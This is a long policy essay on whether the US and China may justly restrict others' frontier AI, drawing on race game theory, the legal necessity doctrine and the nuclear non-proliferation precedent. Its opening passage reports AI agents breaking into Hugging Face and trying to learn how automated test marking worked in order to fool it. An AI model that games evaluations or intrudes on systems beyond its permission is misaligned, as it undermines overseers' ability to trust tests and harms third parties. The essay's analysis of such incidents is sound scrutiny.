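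None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the number of break-ins. But they are evidence against the claim that American companies already satisfy a rule of "no unsafe builders". A developer that needs a week to discover that hundreds of its agents are attacking another company does not reliably control its systems.

The two companies' behaviour afterwards is evidence in their favour. OpenAI published a 37-page account and stopped using the unreleased model involved. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about the two victims that had noticed nothing, but it published anyway. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic encourages other laboratories to search their own records in the same way. The OECD records that the company also temporarily halted training and strengthened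 its security. A builder that looks for its failures and publishes them will seem worse than one that never looks, but it may well be safer.

OpenAI also gave outside investigators access for six days, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them represented METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it. Agents that try to deceive their examiners are a more serious problem for a custodian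 than agents that steal answers, because a company's confidence in its models rests largely on tests.

OpenAI set some of the inquiry's limits. Forlini notes that the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May, and that OpenAI's own report omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* thought the terms were too restrictive for OpenAI to get credit for an independent inquiry, and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*,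 METR itself wants deeper investigations, which could take months and would examine whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

Outsiders know much less about Chinese developers. If most of them publish no safety evaluations, as Anthropic claims, then a similar break-in by a Chinese company's agents might never become public, and the company itself might not know. The lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that these developers are safe and no evidence that they are worse.

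The danger a project poses depends on how capable its model is as well as how careful its builders are. A small laboratory with poor monitoring and a weak model may pose less risk than a large one with good monitoring and a very strong model. The American companies may therefore be the world's most careful builders and still contribute most of the total risk, as the enforcers do in the first row of the table.

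### Who decides that a builder is safe

If a Chinese company's agents had broken into an American platform and the company had taken a week to notice, many people in Washington would surely have cited this as proof that China could not be trusted with frontier AI. Anyone who would have said so needs to explain why the same facts are weaker evidence against OpenAI. They might answer that OpenAI confessed and let investigators in. That is a real difference, but it would count just as much in favour of a Chinese company that did the same.

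In *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson describes a similar double standard in American writing, a widespread belief that the world can live with the bombs of the five official nuclear states but that bombs in poorer countries, especially Muslim ones, would be enormously dangerous. Hawks and doves shared this belief. Even Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked for disarmament for decades, thought "more responsible countries" had to keep nuclear weapons to deter Third World states from using theirs. Gusterson traces the belief to what Edward Said called Orientalism, a Western habit of imagining the East as the West's opposite, impulsive and treacherous rather than rational and honest.

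Gusterson then checks the usual arguments against the history of the Cold War. One is that missiles between India and Pakistan would arrive within minutes, while the superpowers' leaders supposedly had half an hour to think. Gusterson replies that the half hour applied only to missiles launched from land, and that each superpower could also fire from submarines near the other's coast. By the 1980s, some feared that accurate missiles with several warheads would force each side to launch at once if it believed itself under attack. He argues from this that deterrence between the superpowers was no more stable than deterrence in South Asia.

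The weapons were also less safe than people assumed. *Nuclear weapons an accident waiting to happen* (Guardian, 2013) recounts how the American authorities kept the problems secret until the Cold War ended. A study sponsored by Congress then graded each type of weapon in the arsenal by its risk of accidentally detonating or scattering plutonium. Of 30 types, three got an A and 12 got a D, the lowest grade. For decades, Americans who called their arsenal safe were relying on assurances that outsiders could not check. The AI companies have been far more open, disclosing their break-ins within weeks of finding them.

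Gusterson's criticism has limits. A poor American safety record does not show that Pakistani weapons are safe, and both countries' weapons may be too dangerous to keep. He concedes that complaints about poor countries spending money on bombs are not necessarily wrong. Builders can also really differ, and a measured difference, such as CAISI's result for DeepSeek, deserves more weight than a stereotype. Gusterson does undermine the assumption that it is obvious which builder is safer before anyone has measured it. Inkstick's *Oriental is for rugs not for foreign policy* extends his argument to Americans who describe China as simply evil and about to collapse, and adds that offending countries whose cooperation one needs is a poor way to prevent proliferation. Anthropic's paper avoids the cruder version of this stereotype because it directs its criticism at the ruling party and supports some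 of it with test results.

A custodian can be sincere and still be the wrong judge of its own safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes about the dangers of AI but thinks he should not set the pace of its development. Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei is not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that he can revise them when they get in the company's way.

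Karpf is especially doubtful about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators without that backing, working beside engineers who earn several times as much, would soon apply for jobs at the company or be outmatched. He thinks the result would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its fraud came to light. He also cites the critic SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

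METR's work at OpenAI counts partly against this, because its investigators published a more troubling account than OpenAI's first one. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, much as Karpf would predict.

Karpf wants governments to do the judging. That makes sense when the custodian is a company, but in the clean-hands dispute the custodian is a state. If the US government rates American laboratories as safe and Chinese ones as unsafe, it is certifying its own side, just as Anthropic would be if it certified itself. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. Its tests may be sound, but an official in Beijing or Brasília has good reason to want someone else to repeat them. Until someone does, the enforcer is asking third parties to accept a restriction without independent confirmation.

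### Safe from what

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the dangers of AI into accidents, misuse, and structural risks, which come from changed incentives such as those of a race. In an accident, a system does harm that nobody intended, as at Hugging Face. In misuse, someone uses a system to do harm, as a criminal might with a stolen copy. Third parties also face another danger, domination, in which the custodian uses its control of the technology to make others obey it or depend on it.

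Others may still fear domination by a builder that guards well against accidents and misuse. Good custody may even make domination easier, because if a model never escapes and nobody can steal it, only its owner controls it. A pharmacist who keeps her cupboard locked may never lose a dose, but if hers is the only pharmacy for a hundred miles, she can charge what she likes and turn away people who have quarrelled with her.

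Anthropic's paper describes two futures and presents one as the outcome to aim for. In that future, by 2028, American AI supports the world economy, Chinese companies sell to few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and the United States has leverage over Beijing on AI, trade and strategy. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta might reasonably see this as dependence on one foreign power, which showed in June 2026 that it could order a company to cut every foreign user off from its newest models.

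Anthropic can answer that somebody is going to lead, and that a democracy is less likely to abuse the position. Its evidence about Xinjiang is relevant because it concerns what a government does with AI that works as intended. Many third parties would probably choose American dominance over Chinese if they had to choose. But elections and courts mainly protect people who can vote or sue, and the people export controls affect most are foreigners who can do neither. Emery-Xu and colleagues also observe that the United States did not exploit its brief nuclear monopoly as fully as it might have, but they see no reason to assume that whoever first builds transformative AI will show the same restraint.

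Protection against domination can conflict with protection against accidents. Every extra builder adds a source of accidents but also gives countries that do not want to depend on a single power another supplier. At present, a government that cannot get an American model can usually download a Chinese one. If the United States and China jointly enforced limits on everyone else, they might ease their race and make accidents less likely, but a country that one of them refused could no longer turn to the other.

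## The reply that building is necessary for now

An enforcer can admit that its own projects are dangerous and still deny being a hypocrite. It can say that it would gladly stop if everyone did, but that stopping alone would give the lead to a hostile or less careful rival. On this account, it builds because of what the rival is doing, not because it has exempted itself from the rule. Similarly, a police officer who breaks the speed limit to catch a speeding driver still has the standing to ticket him.

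The enforcer has to meet a lower standard for this reply than for the claim to be a safer custodian, because even a fairly careless builder might be right to fear a worse one. If the fear is justified and the government is acting on it, the fear is the kind of reason Fritz and Miller accept for treating oneself differently. But the reply defends only the enforcer's own building, so denying chips to a country that threatens nobody needs a separate defence.

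### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, reduces the decision to a game between two equally matched countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk, without knowing what the other will choose. One of them then builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The winner receives *A* and the loser receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, each country receives *c* less, where *c* represents the risk of catastrophe.

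The table shows the enforcer's expected payoff with invented values of 10 for *A*, 2 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*.

| What the two powers do | Small danger (*c* = 1) | Large danger (*c* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Only the enforcer races | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Both race | 5 | 2 |
| Only the enforcer holds back | 2.6 | −0.4 |

When the danger is small, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both countries race and get 5 each, although they could have had 6 each by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is large, a country does better to hold back if its rival does, but should still race if the rival races. Both holding back and both racing are then stable, and a country that would prefer to hold back will race unless it has some assurance that the other will hold back too. The game changes from the first kind to the second when *c*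 exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before counting the danger, and is 2.4 in this example.

An enforcer can honestly say "we would stop if they did" only when the danger is large. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race even against a rival it knew was holding back. Trusting the rival would not be enough to make it stop, though it might sign a treaty that neither side could secretly break.

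The best support for the necessity reply is that one-sided restraint is the worst outcome in both columns. That result depends on *c* being the same whether one country races or both do. If it is, a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making anybody safer. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work might change. If a second racer added more than 2.4 to the danger, holding back would be the better choice even against a racing rival. That is quite possible if close competitors cut corners on safety.

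*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so whoever pauses alone becomes less secure, and both sides cut safety work to the minimum. The formula leaves out the harm of losing control of the technology. It may describe how some governments think, but an enforcer that calls frontier AI too dangerous for others cannot use it to explain its own conduct.

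Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption behind the case for racing is a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost everything, would let its owner overpower any other state. But a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its maker if it escaped. Whoever controlled it would have more power at home than a democracy could easily check, and rivals would have reason to attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expected others to, as in the right-hand column of the table. Their argument does not apply to someone who expects AI to improve gradually and wants a modest lead.

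Abraham and colleagues extend their game over many rounds, any of which might bring AGI. With the small-danger numbers above, mutual restraint is stable only if it gives a higher payoff than racing alone in the rounds before AGI arrives. The required margin is about 0.16 per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, but 1.4 if the chance is 50 percent. If that chance rises while a government builds "for now" and waits for a better moment to negotiate, agreement may become harder to reach.

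### A model with four regimes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out to show that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. Their paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review. It uses four parameters:

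- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the leader is ahead. It is zero when the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so a *C* of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it determines how far luck can overcome a lead.

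Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but costs it speed. If *r* is the chance that the rival would win when both behave alike, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival once

*C* > (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *r* − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival once

*C* > (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *r* − 1

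These thresholds produce four regimes. In "Preemption" both states race. In "Trust" each would pause if assured that the other would too. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. The next table gives the thresholds when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. The gap of 0.2 is slightly more than the 0.15 that a racer gains on a pausing rival.

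| Cost of losing control above which a state pauses | Level (gap 0) | Leader ahead (gap 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Leader, even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard, even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues do not discuss export controls, but denying chips to a rival that is behind is an attempt to widen the gap. If it succeeds, these figures imply that the leader should be more willing to pause. When the two are level, pausing while the rival races is justified only if losing control is about nine times as bad as winning is good. With the wider gap, 1.4 times is enough. The enforcer's claim that it has to keep building therefore weakens as the denial succeeds.

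Denial has a mixed effect on the laggard. If the laggard rates the harm from losing control at 3, it would join a mutual pause when the two states are level but races once it has fallen behind. If the rating is 5, two level states might pause or might keep racing because they don't trust each other, while two unequal states both pause. The laggard pauses in that case only if the leader does too. If the leader widens the gap and keeps racing, the laggard also keeps racing unless it rates the harm at 16.4 or more, so that combination is the least likely to persuade it to stop.

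Refusing chips may also raise the winner's advantage, which in this model partly reflects hostility between the two states. Sharing the benefits of AI would lower that advantage. If *W* fell from 1 to 0.7 between evenly matched states, the cost at which both could agree to pause would drop from 1.6 to about 0.8.

In the model, a state that pauses can still win. It wins about 18 percent of the time against an equal rival that races, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. "Pausing" here is therefore closer to building very carefully than to stopping. If pausing removed a state from the contest, the same formulas would always favour racing against a rival that races, however terrible the loss of control. The preprint thus does little to answer an enforcer that refuses to stop alone, but it poses more of a problem for one that refuses even to slow down.

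All of these models assume a rival that is able and inclined to compete. As evidence that China is such a rival, Roussel and colleagues report the American Enterprise Institute's point that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, soon after the call for a ban. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is a plainer account of the preprint. A reader who commented on it objects that the race is mostly an American idea and that China mainly wants cheap models for industry. That is only partly reassuring, because Chinese companies are close behind American ones. But if they depend on copying American models, as Washington alleges, an American slowdown would slow them too.

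### The legal conditions for pleading necessity

When Germany invaded Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. International lawyers have since tried to keep the excuse within limits. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations publishes with an official commentary, lets a state plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if:

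1. the act protects an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
2. it is the only way to do so;
3. it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community;
4. the state has not contributed to the situation.

No treaty forbids building frontier AI, so the AI powers have no breach to excuse. The conditions for pleading necessity are still a good moral test, because lawyers designed them for cases where a state harms others who have done nothing wrong, and most third parties are in that position.

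The peril claimed in this reply is that a rival will take the lead. The commentary requires evidence that the peril exists, not just apprehension, though experts may disagree about the details. A distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain. The state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether these conditions are met. A hostile power with a decisive lead in AI would be a grave peril, but for the United States it is not obviously imminent while China is behind and short of chips. China can make this plea more easily because its rival is already ahead.

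The second condition is harder for both powers. The commentary rules out the plea if another lawful option exists, even a costlier or less convenient one, and those options include cooperation with other states. When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil, but only after other remedies had failed, and no state protested. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas to save the seals from extermination, but it described the ban as provisional and offered to negotiate a lasting agreement with Britain. An AI power that followed Russia's example would keep building while proposing specific limits on building to its rival.

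So far neither power has publicly made such an offer and had it refused. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that September's modest results may be close to the most the two governments can achieve together. If so, cooperation may not be possible at present. But that limit depends partly on what the governments choose. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that resists guardrails to keep its lead is partly responsible for the lack of an agreement.

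Whether building harms others' essential interests depends on what would happen otherwise. A project with a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would plainly fail the third condition if nobody else were going to take that risk. If the rival would take it anyway, the enforcer can argue that its own project adds little danger. That argument again depends on how much danger a second project adds, and the people exposed to the danger have had no say in the estimate.

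### A race of one's own making

Hungary failed the fourth condition in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* case, which concerned dams on the Danube. It had abandoned its part of the project and pleaded ecological necessity. The International Court of Justice accepted that necessity can excuse a breach but rejected Hungary's plea, partly because Hungary had helped bring about the situation. According to the United Nations commentary, a state's contribution defeats the plea only if it is substantial rather than incidental.

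Both AI powers probably fail this test. American companies started the race and still lead it. The US government encouraged them, for example by stressing national leadership in the White House's AI plan of July 2025. China joined later, but its companies now follow closely enough to give Americans a reason to hurry. Abraham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each country's decision to accelerate pressures the others to do the same. A power in that loop is responding to a danger that it also adds to. The United States may have contributed more, but the commentary does not require a state to be the main cause.

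It would be harsh to require a power that contributed to the race to stop whatever the consequences. Suppose a farmer carelessly lets a bonfire spread towards a village and can save the village only by cutting a firebreak through his neighbour's orchard. He should cut down the trees, but he owes the neighbour for them and cannot complain of bad luck. An AI power that helped to start the race may likewise be right to keep building if stopping while others continued would cause a disaster, but it would then owe something to the countries that bear the risk.

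The farmer has no excuse for cutting down the orchard if he keeps feeding the fire. A power that builds faster than its rival forces it to is in much the same position, because it is creating the emergency it cites.

### When the rivals enforce together

The necessity reply is hardest to maintain when the two AI powers act together to restrict others. Each says it must build because of the other. They are like two feuding landowners who keep armed guards out of fear of each other, then join forces to disarm the village. The villagers can ask why two people strong enough to disarm a village cannot agree to disarm each other.

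No such regime exists, but the two governments share an interest in restraining others. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". In November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he described their new dialogue as a way to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. Such an agreement could grow into joint limits on third parties while both powers kept building.

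To run such a regime, the powers would have to agree on which systems to forbid, share information about who was building them, and trust each other not to secretly supply a favoured ally. They would need most of the same arrangements to limit themselves, and once they had shut everyone else out, each would have only its partner to fear.

Their best answer is that it is harder to verify a limit between equals than to deny inputs to weaker countries. A power that controls the supply of chips can refuse to sell them without inspecting laboratories or trusting anyone's word. A small country that cheats must first gather chips, engineers and electricity, which gives others time to notice, whereas a great power already has all of these and may have unpublished models as well. Its rival would have to look inside secret projects to be sure it was complying, and could not force it to stop without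 risking a war.

This is a serious difficulty. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification partly because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stand apart from the economy. That description would fit a secret military programme better than the frontier systems of 2026, which companies develop as commercial products.

But verification doesn't have to be perfect. In the large-danger version of the RAND game, a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. The required confidence is 2.4 divided by the danger, *c*, so it would fall to 24 percent if *c* were 10 instead of 4. The more dangerous an enforcer says AI is, the less assurance it should need before holding back, so it cannot justify restraining others by calling AI catastrophic and then demand near-certainty before restraining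 itself.

The two powers also have more leverage over each other than third parties have over either. The United States can withhold chips and China can withhold rare earths, as each has shown. Either could use such measures to punish the other for cheating on a limit, but it would need another way to detect the cheating.

The difficulty of verification could explain why a joint regime began with limits on others, and why the two powers' limits on themselves were looser at first. It would not excuse a regime in which they never tried to limit themselves, because under Article 25 a state cannot plead necessity just because the alternative is harder.

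### Keeping level, keeping a lead or widening it

Necessity excuses an act only to the extent that the act is needed. The police officer may speed during the chase but not on her way home. The commentary cites the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. When Britain and the United States settled the dispute five years later, the British envoy accepted that such an act must last "for the shortest possible period" and stay within the narrowest limits.

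If the danger is that a rival will pull ahead, necessity most clearly justifies keeping level. It can also justify a modest lead, because estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are rough, secret projects may be further along than public ones, and a country that has slowed down needs time to speed up again. But a government that holds a lead as insurance has room to slow down while its rival is behind. If it uses the whole lead to build still more capable models, it is pursuing an advantage and needs a different justification.

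A power can widen its lead by slowing its rival or by speeding itself up. Amodei's plan to slow American companies while holding China back is at least consistent with the claim that building is necessary, provided the extra time goes into safety. Speeding up is much harder to defend, because it adds to the danger from the enforcer's own systems and gives the rival another reason to hurry.

Even slowing the rival has a risk that the simple games leave out. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not grasp what is at stake, cannot see the project, or think they can still win. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel that VOA reported on, McGuire said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief makes talks on cooperation harder, but on Katzke and Futerman's reasoning it also makes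 China less tempted to attack American data centres. Widening the gap could end that belief and make an attack more tempting.

Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. A country that fears a rival's AI has good reason to strengthen its cyber defences, use existing models more widely and keep its industry competitive. None of this requires it to build the most capable general system it can.

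Other countries can plead necessity too. China can say that it must build because the United States is ahead and trying to hold it back. India or Brazil can say that it cannot risk depending on either. An enforcer that accepts the excuse for itself has to explain why it does not work for them. It might reply that necessity covers only acts that would actually protect the country, and that a state with no hope of catching up gains no protection by trying. That is a fair answer to a small country acting alone, but a weaker one to several middle-sized countries that pool their money and engineers, particularly if the main thing stopping them is the enforcer's refusal to sell them chips.

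## The reply that restraint will come later, and the nuclear precedent

An enforcer can concede that its rule is unequal and ask others to accept the inequality temporarily. It keeps building frontier systems while they do not, and in exchange it promises to limit itself later. If the promise is sincere, the enforcer is asking for a delay in complying with the rule rather than an exemption from it.

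Suppose a couple agree that she will work in a shop while he trains as a doctor, and that he will then support her through a degree of her own. Nobody would call him a hypocrite for studying while she works. But when his turn comes, he has a doctor's salary and she has spent six years in the shop. He no longer needs her wages, so she has nothing to withhold if he changes his mind. He may still keep his word because he loves her, or because a divorce court would hold him to it. An AI power that promises restraint once its lead is secure will face the same temptation to break its word, probably with no court to enforce the promise.

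*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt such a promise. The first, the "power shift problem", is that penalties that deter a government today may matter little to it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second, the "type shift problem", is that a government's goals can change. A new leader may not care about a predecessor's promise, and even the same leader may want different things once domination looks possible. The paper discusses a narrower promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, but both problems apply equally to a promise to stop building.

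Ukraine's experience shows why a promise of later restraint may not be kept. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads left on its soil, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia was then weak and wanted the warheads back. Twenty years later Russia was stronger and had a different president, and it seized Crimea.

Governments could reply that restraint will come later, but neither AI power has yet promised other countries that it will limit itself. The closest proposal is part of Amodei's September plan, in which democracies would keep their lead while trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he imagined a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors, compared it to the treaties that capped American and Soviet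 missiles, and said it was at the very edge of what is possible.

A promise can justify a sacrifice only if the people making the sacrifice have accepted the promise. If the trainee doctor had taken his wife's wages without asking, his promise would not have justified it. Countries that cannot buy advanced chips have not agreed to go without them in return for anything. Most of the world did accept such a bargain over nuclear weapons.

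### The bargain of 1968

The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed, and by the early 1960s governments expected the bomb to spread widely. In an essay for Asterisk, Carl Robichaud recalls President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 states might be able to build one by the 1970s. To prevent this, the United States and the Soviet Union began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965, which led to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

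The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. These five may not help anyone else get the bomb. All other members renounce it and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they received help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament.

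The promise is in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The matching drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union put forward in August 1967 had no binding article on disarmament, and Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for one. The final text commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. It sets no deadline and appoints nobody to decide whether a government is negotiating in good faith.

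McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, summarizes the deal as eventual disarmament by some states in return for the others staying non-nuclear. But countries without the bomb had to renounce it when they joined, while the armed states only had to negotiate at some later date. Inspectors checked only the non-nuclear countries' compliance.

The states without nuclear weapons did have some leverage, because the treaty was set to run for only 25 years after it took effect in 1970. Its members would then decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. A country unhappy with progress on disarmament could hope to make its support for an extension depend on improvements.

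### How the others gave up their leverage

In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote. The nuclear-armed members had lobbied hard for this. In exchange they accepted tougher reviews every five years and a list of objectives, including a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending the production of bomb fuel, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The conference also called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which helped persuade Arab governments to accept the extension.

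Governments met few of these objectives. They finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect. The United States has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The talks on bomb fuel have produced no agreement. Countries without the bomb had given up the chance to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse in return for this second set of promises. They had a good reason, since many feared a neighbour's bomb more than they resented the American one, and a treaty that might expire would not have protected them.

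The promises became more explicit in 2000, when the treaty's members, including all five recognized nuclear states, agreed on thirteen practical steps. One was an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals. Another was to preserve the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had limited their defences against each other's missiles.

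The United States left that treaty in 2002. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which studies how such agreements end, quotes President George W. Bush's complaint that the treaty hindered defence against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Bush withdrew under a clause that let either side leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Clinton administration had also accepted the thirteen steps, but the Bush administration did not consider them binding. This is the type shift problem in an ordinary democracy, without AI or an unusual change in power to explain it.

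### What Article VI requires

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges were deeply divided over whether a state could ever lawfully use such weapons, but they held unanimously that states are obliged to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. On this reading, a state that negotiates for decades without result has not done what it promised. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, however.

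Christopher Ford, then a US official in charge of non-proliferation diplomacy, defended a much narrower reading in *Debating Disarmament* (2007). He pointed out that Article VI requires parties to pursue negotiations but not to finish them. Since nobody can guarantee that other governments will agree, he thought it odd to hold one state responsible for the outcome. The negotiators of 1968 had also considered proposals for specific disarmament measures and left them out. Ford thought the court had added a duty that is not in the text, and that the thirteen steps were political statements without legal force. He stressed that Article VI binds every party, so countries without nuclear weapons share responsibility for creating the conditions for disarmament.

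Ford has a good case on the wording, though "in good faith" must exclude a government that negotiates with no intention of ever agreeing. But his reading makes it harder to use the treaty to justify inequality. If the armed states promised only to hold talks, they gave very little in return for the others' permanent renunciation of nuclear weapons, and the treaty needs some other justification. On the stronger reading, they promised to disarm and have not done so. An AI power that offered to "work towards" restraint would also have to choose between a promise too weak to justify much and a stronger one that it might have to keep.

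In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding ruling from the International Court of Justice that all nine nuclear-armed states had failed to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so the other six could ignore the suits. In 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three cases, finding that no legal dispute existed when they were filed because the three countries could not have known that the Marshall Islands was accusing them of breaching an obligation. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. American courts dismissed a separate suit against the United States, ruling that judges could not enforce Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

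No court has ever decided whether a nuclear-armed state broke its promise to pursue disarmament. The non-nuclear countries can complain at conferences every five years, but no court can judge the armed states without their consent.

In 2017 a large group of countries stopped waiting and wrote a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons, so the treaty does not bind any state that does. It has no end date, and members must give a year's notice to leave. The treaty lets countries say that the same rule should apply to everyone, and its supporters hope it will make the weapons disreputable.

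### "Nuclear apartheid"

India never joined the NPT. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in May 1998. A few months later, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister and later foreign minister, defended the 1998 tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in Foreign Affairs. He argued that the treaty permanently divided the world into countries that could rely on nuclear deterrence and countries that could not, and that its extension in 1995 had made the division legitimate. If deterrence kept the peace in Europe, he saw no reason why it should fail in Asia. India had called for universal disarmament for decades and, in his view, had achieved nothing by it, while China had a large arsenal and Pakistan was building one. He wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries.

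Singh objected to the inequality itself. He could not accuse the armed states of breaking a promise to India, because India had refused the bargain. The comparison with apartheid is harsh, since apartheid subjected individual people to a racial hierarchy, while India was a large state that had freely chosen to stay outside a treaty. But it conveys how a temporary exemption looks to those excluded from it once nobody can say when it will end.

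His two remedies would also have affected other countries very differently. Universal disarmament would have removed the inequality, while India's tests only added India to the countries with nuclear weapons. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, made an exception to their rules so that India could buy civilian nuclear technology without giving up its weapons, and Indian complaints about the system became less urgent. Countries that attack an unfair rule sometimes want to abolish it and sometimes want to join those it favours, and the same will probably be true of governments that object to exclusion from frontier AI.

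### Where the promise stands in 2026

The United States and Russia have cut their nuclear arsenals by roughly four-fifths since the end of the Cold War. According to Asterisk, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when it ended. Estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as given in LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026), put Russia at about 5,420 warheads and the United States at 5,042 in January 2026, including some retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The reduction counts against the claim that Article VI achieved nothing, although the end of the Cold War is a more obvious cause than the treaty.

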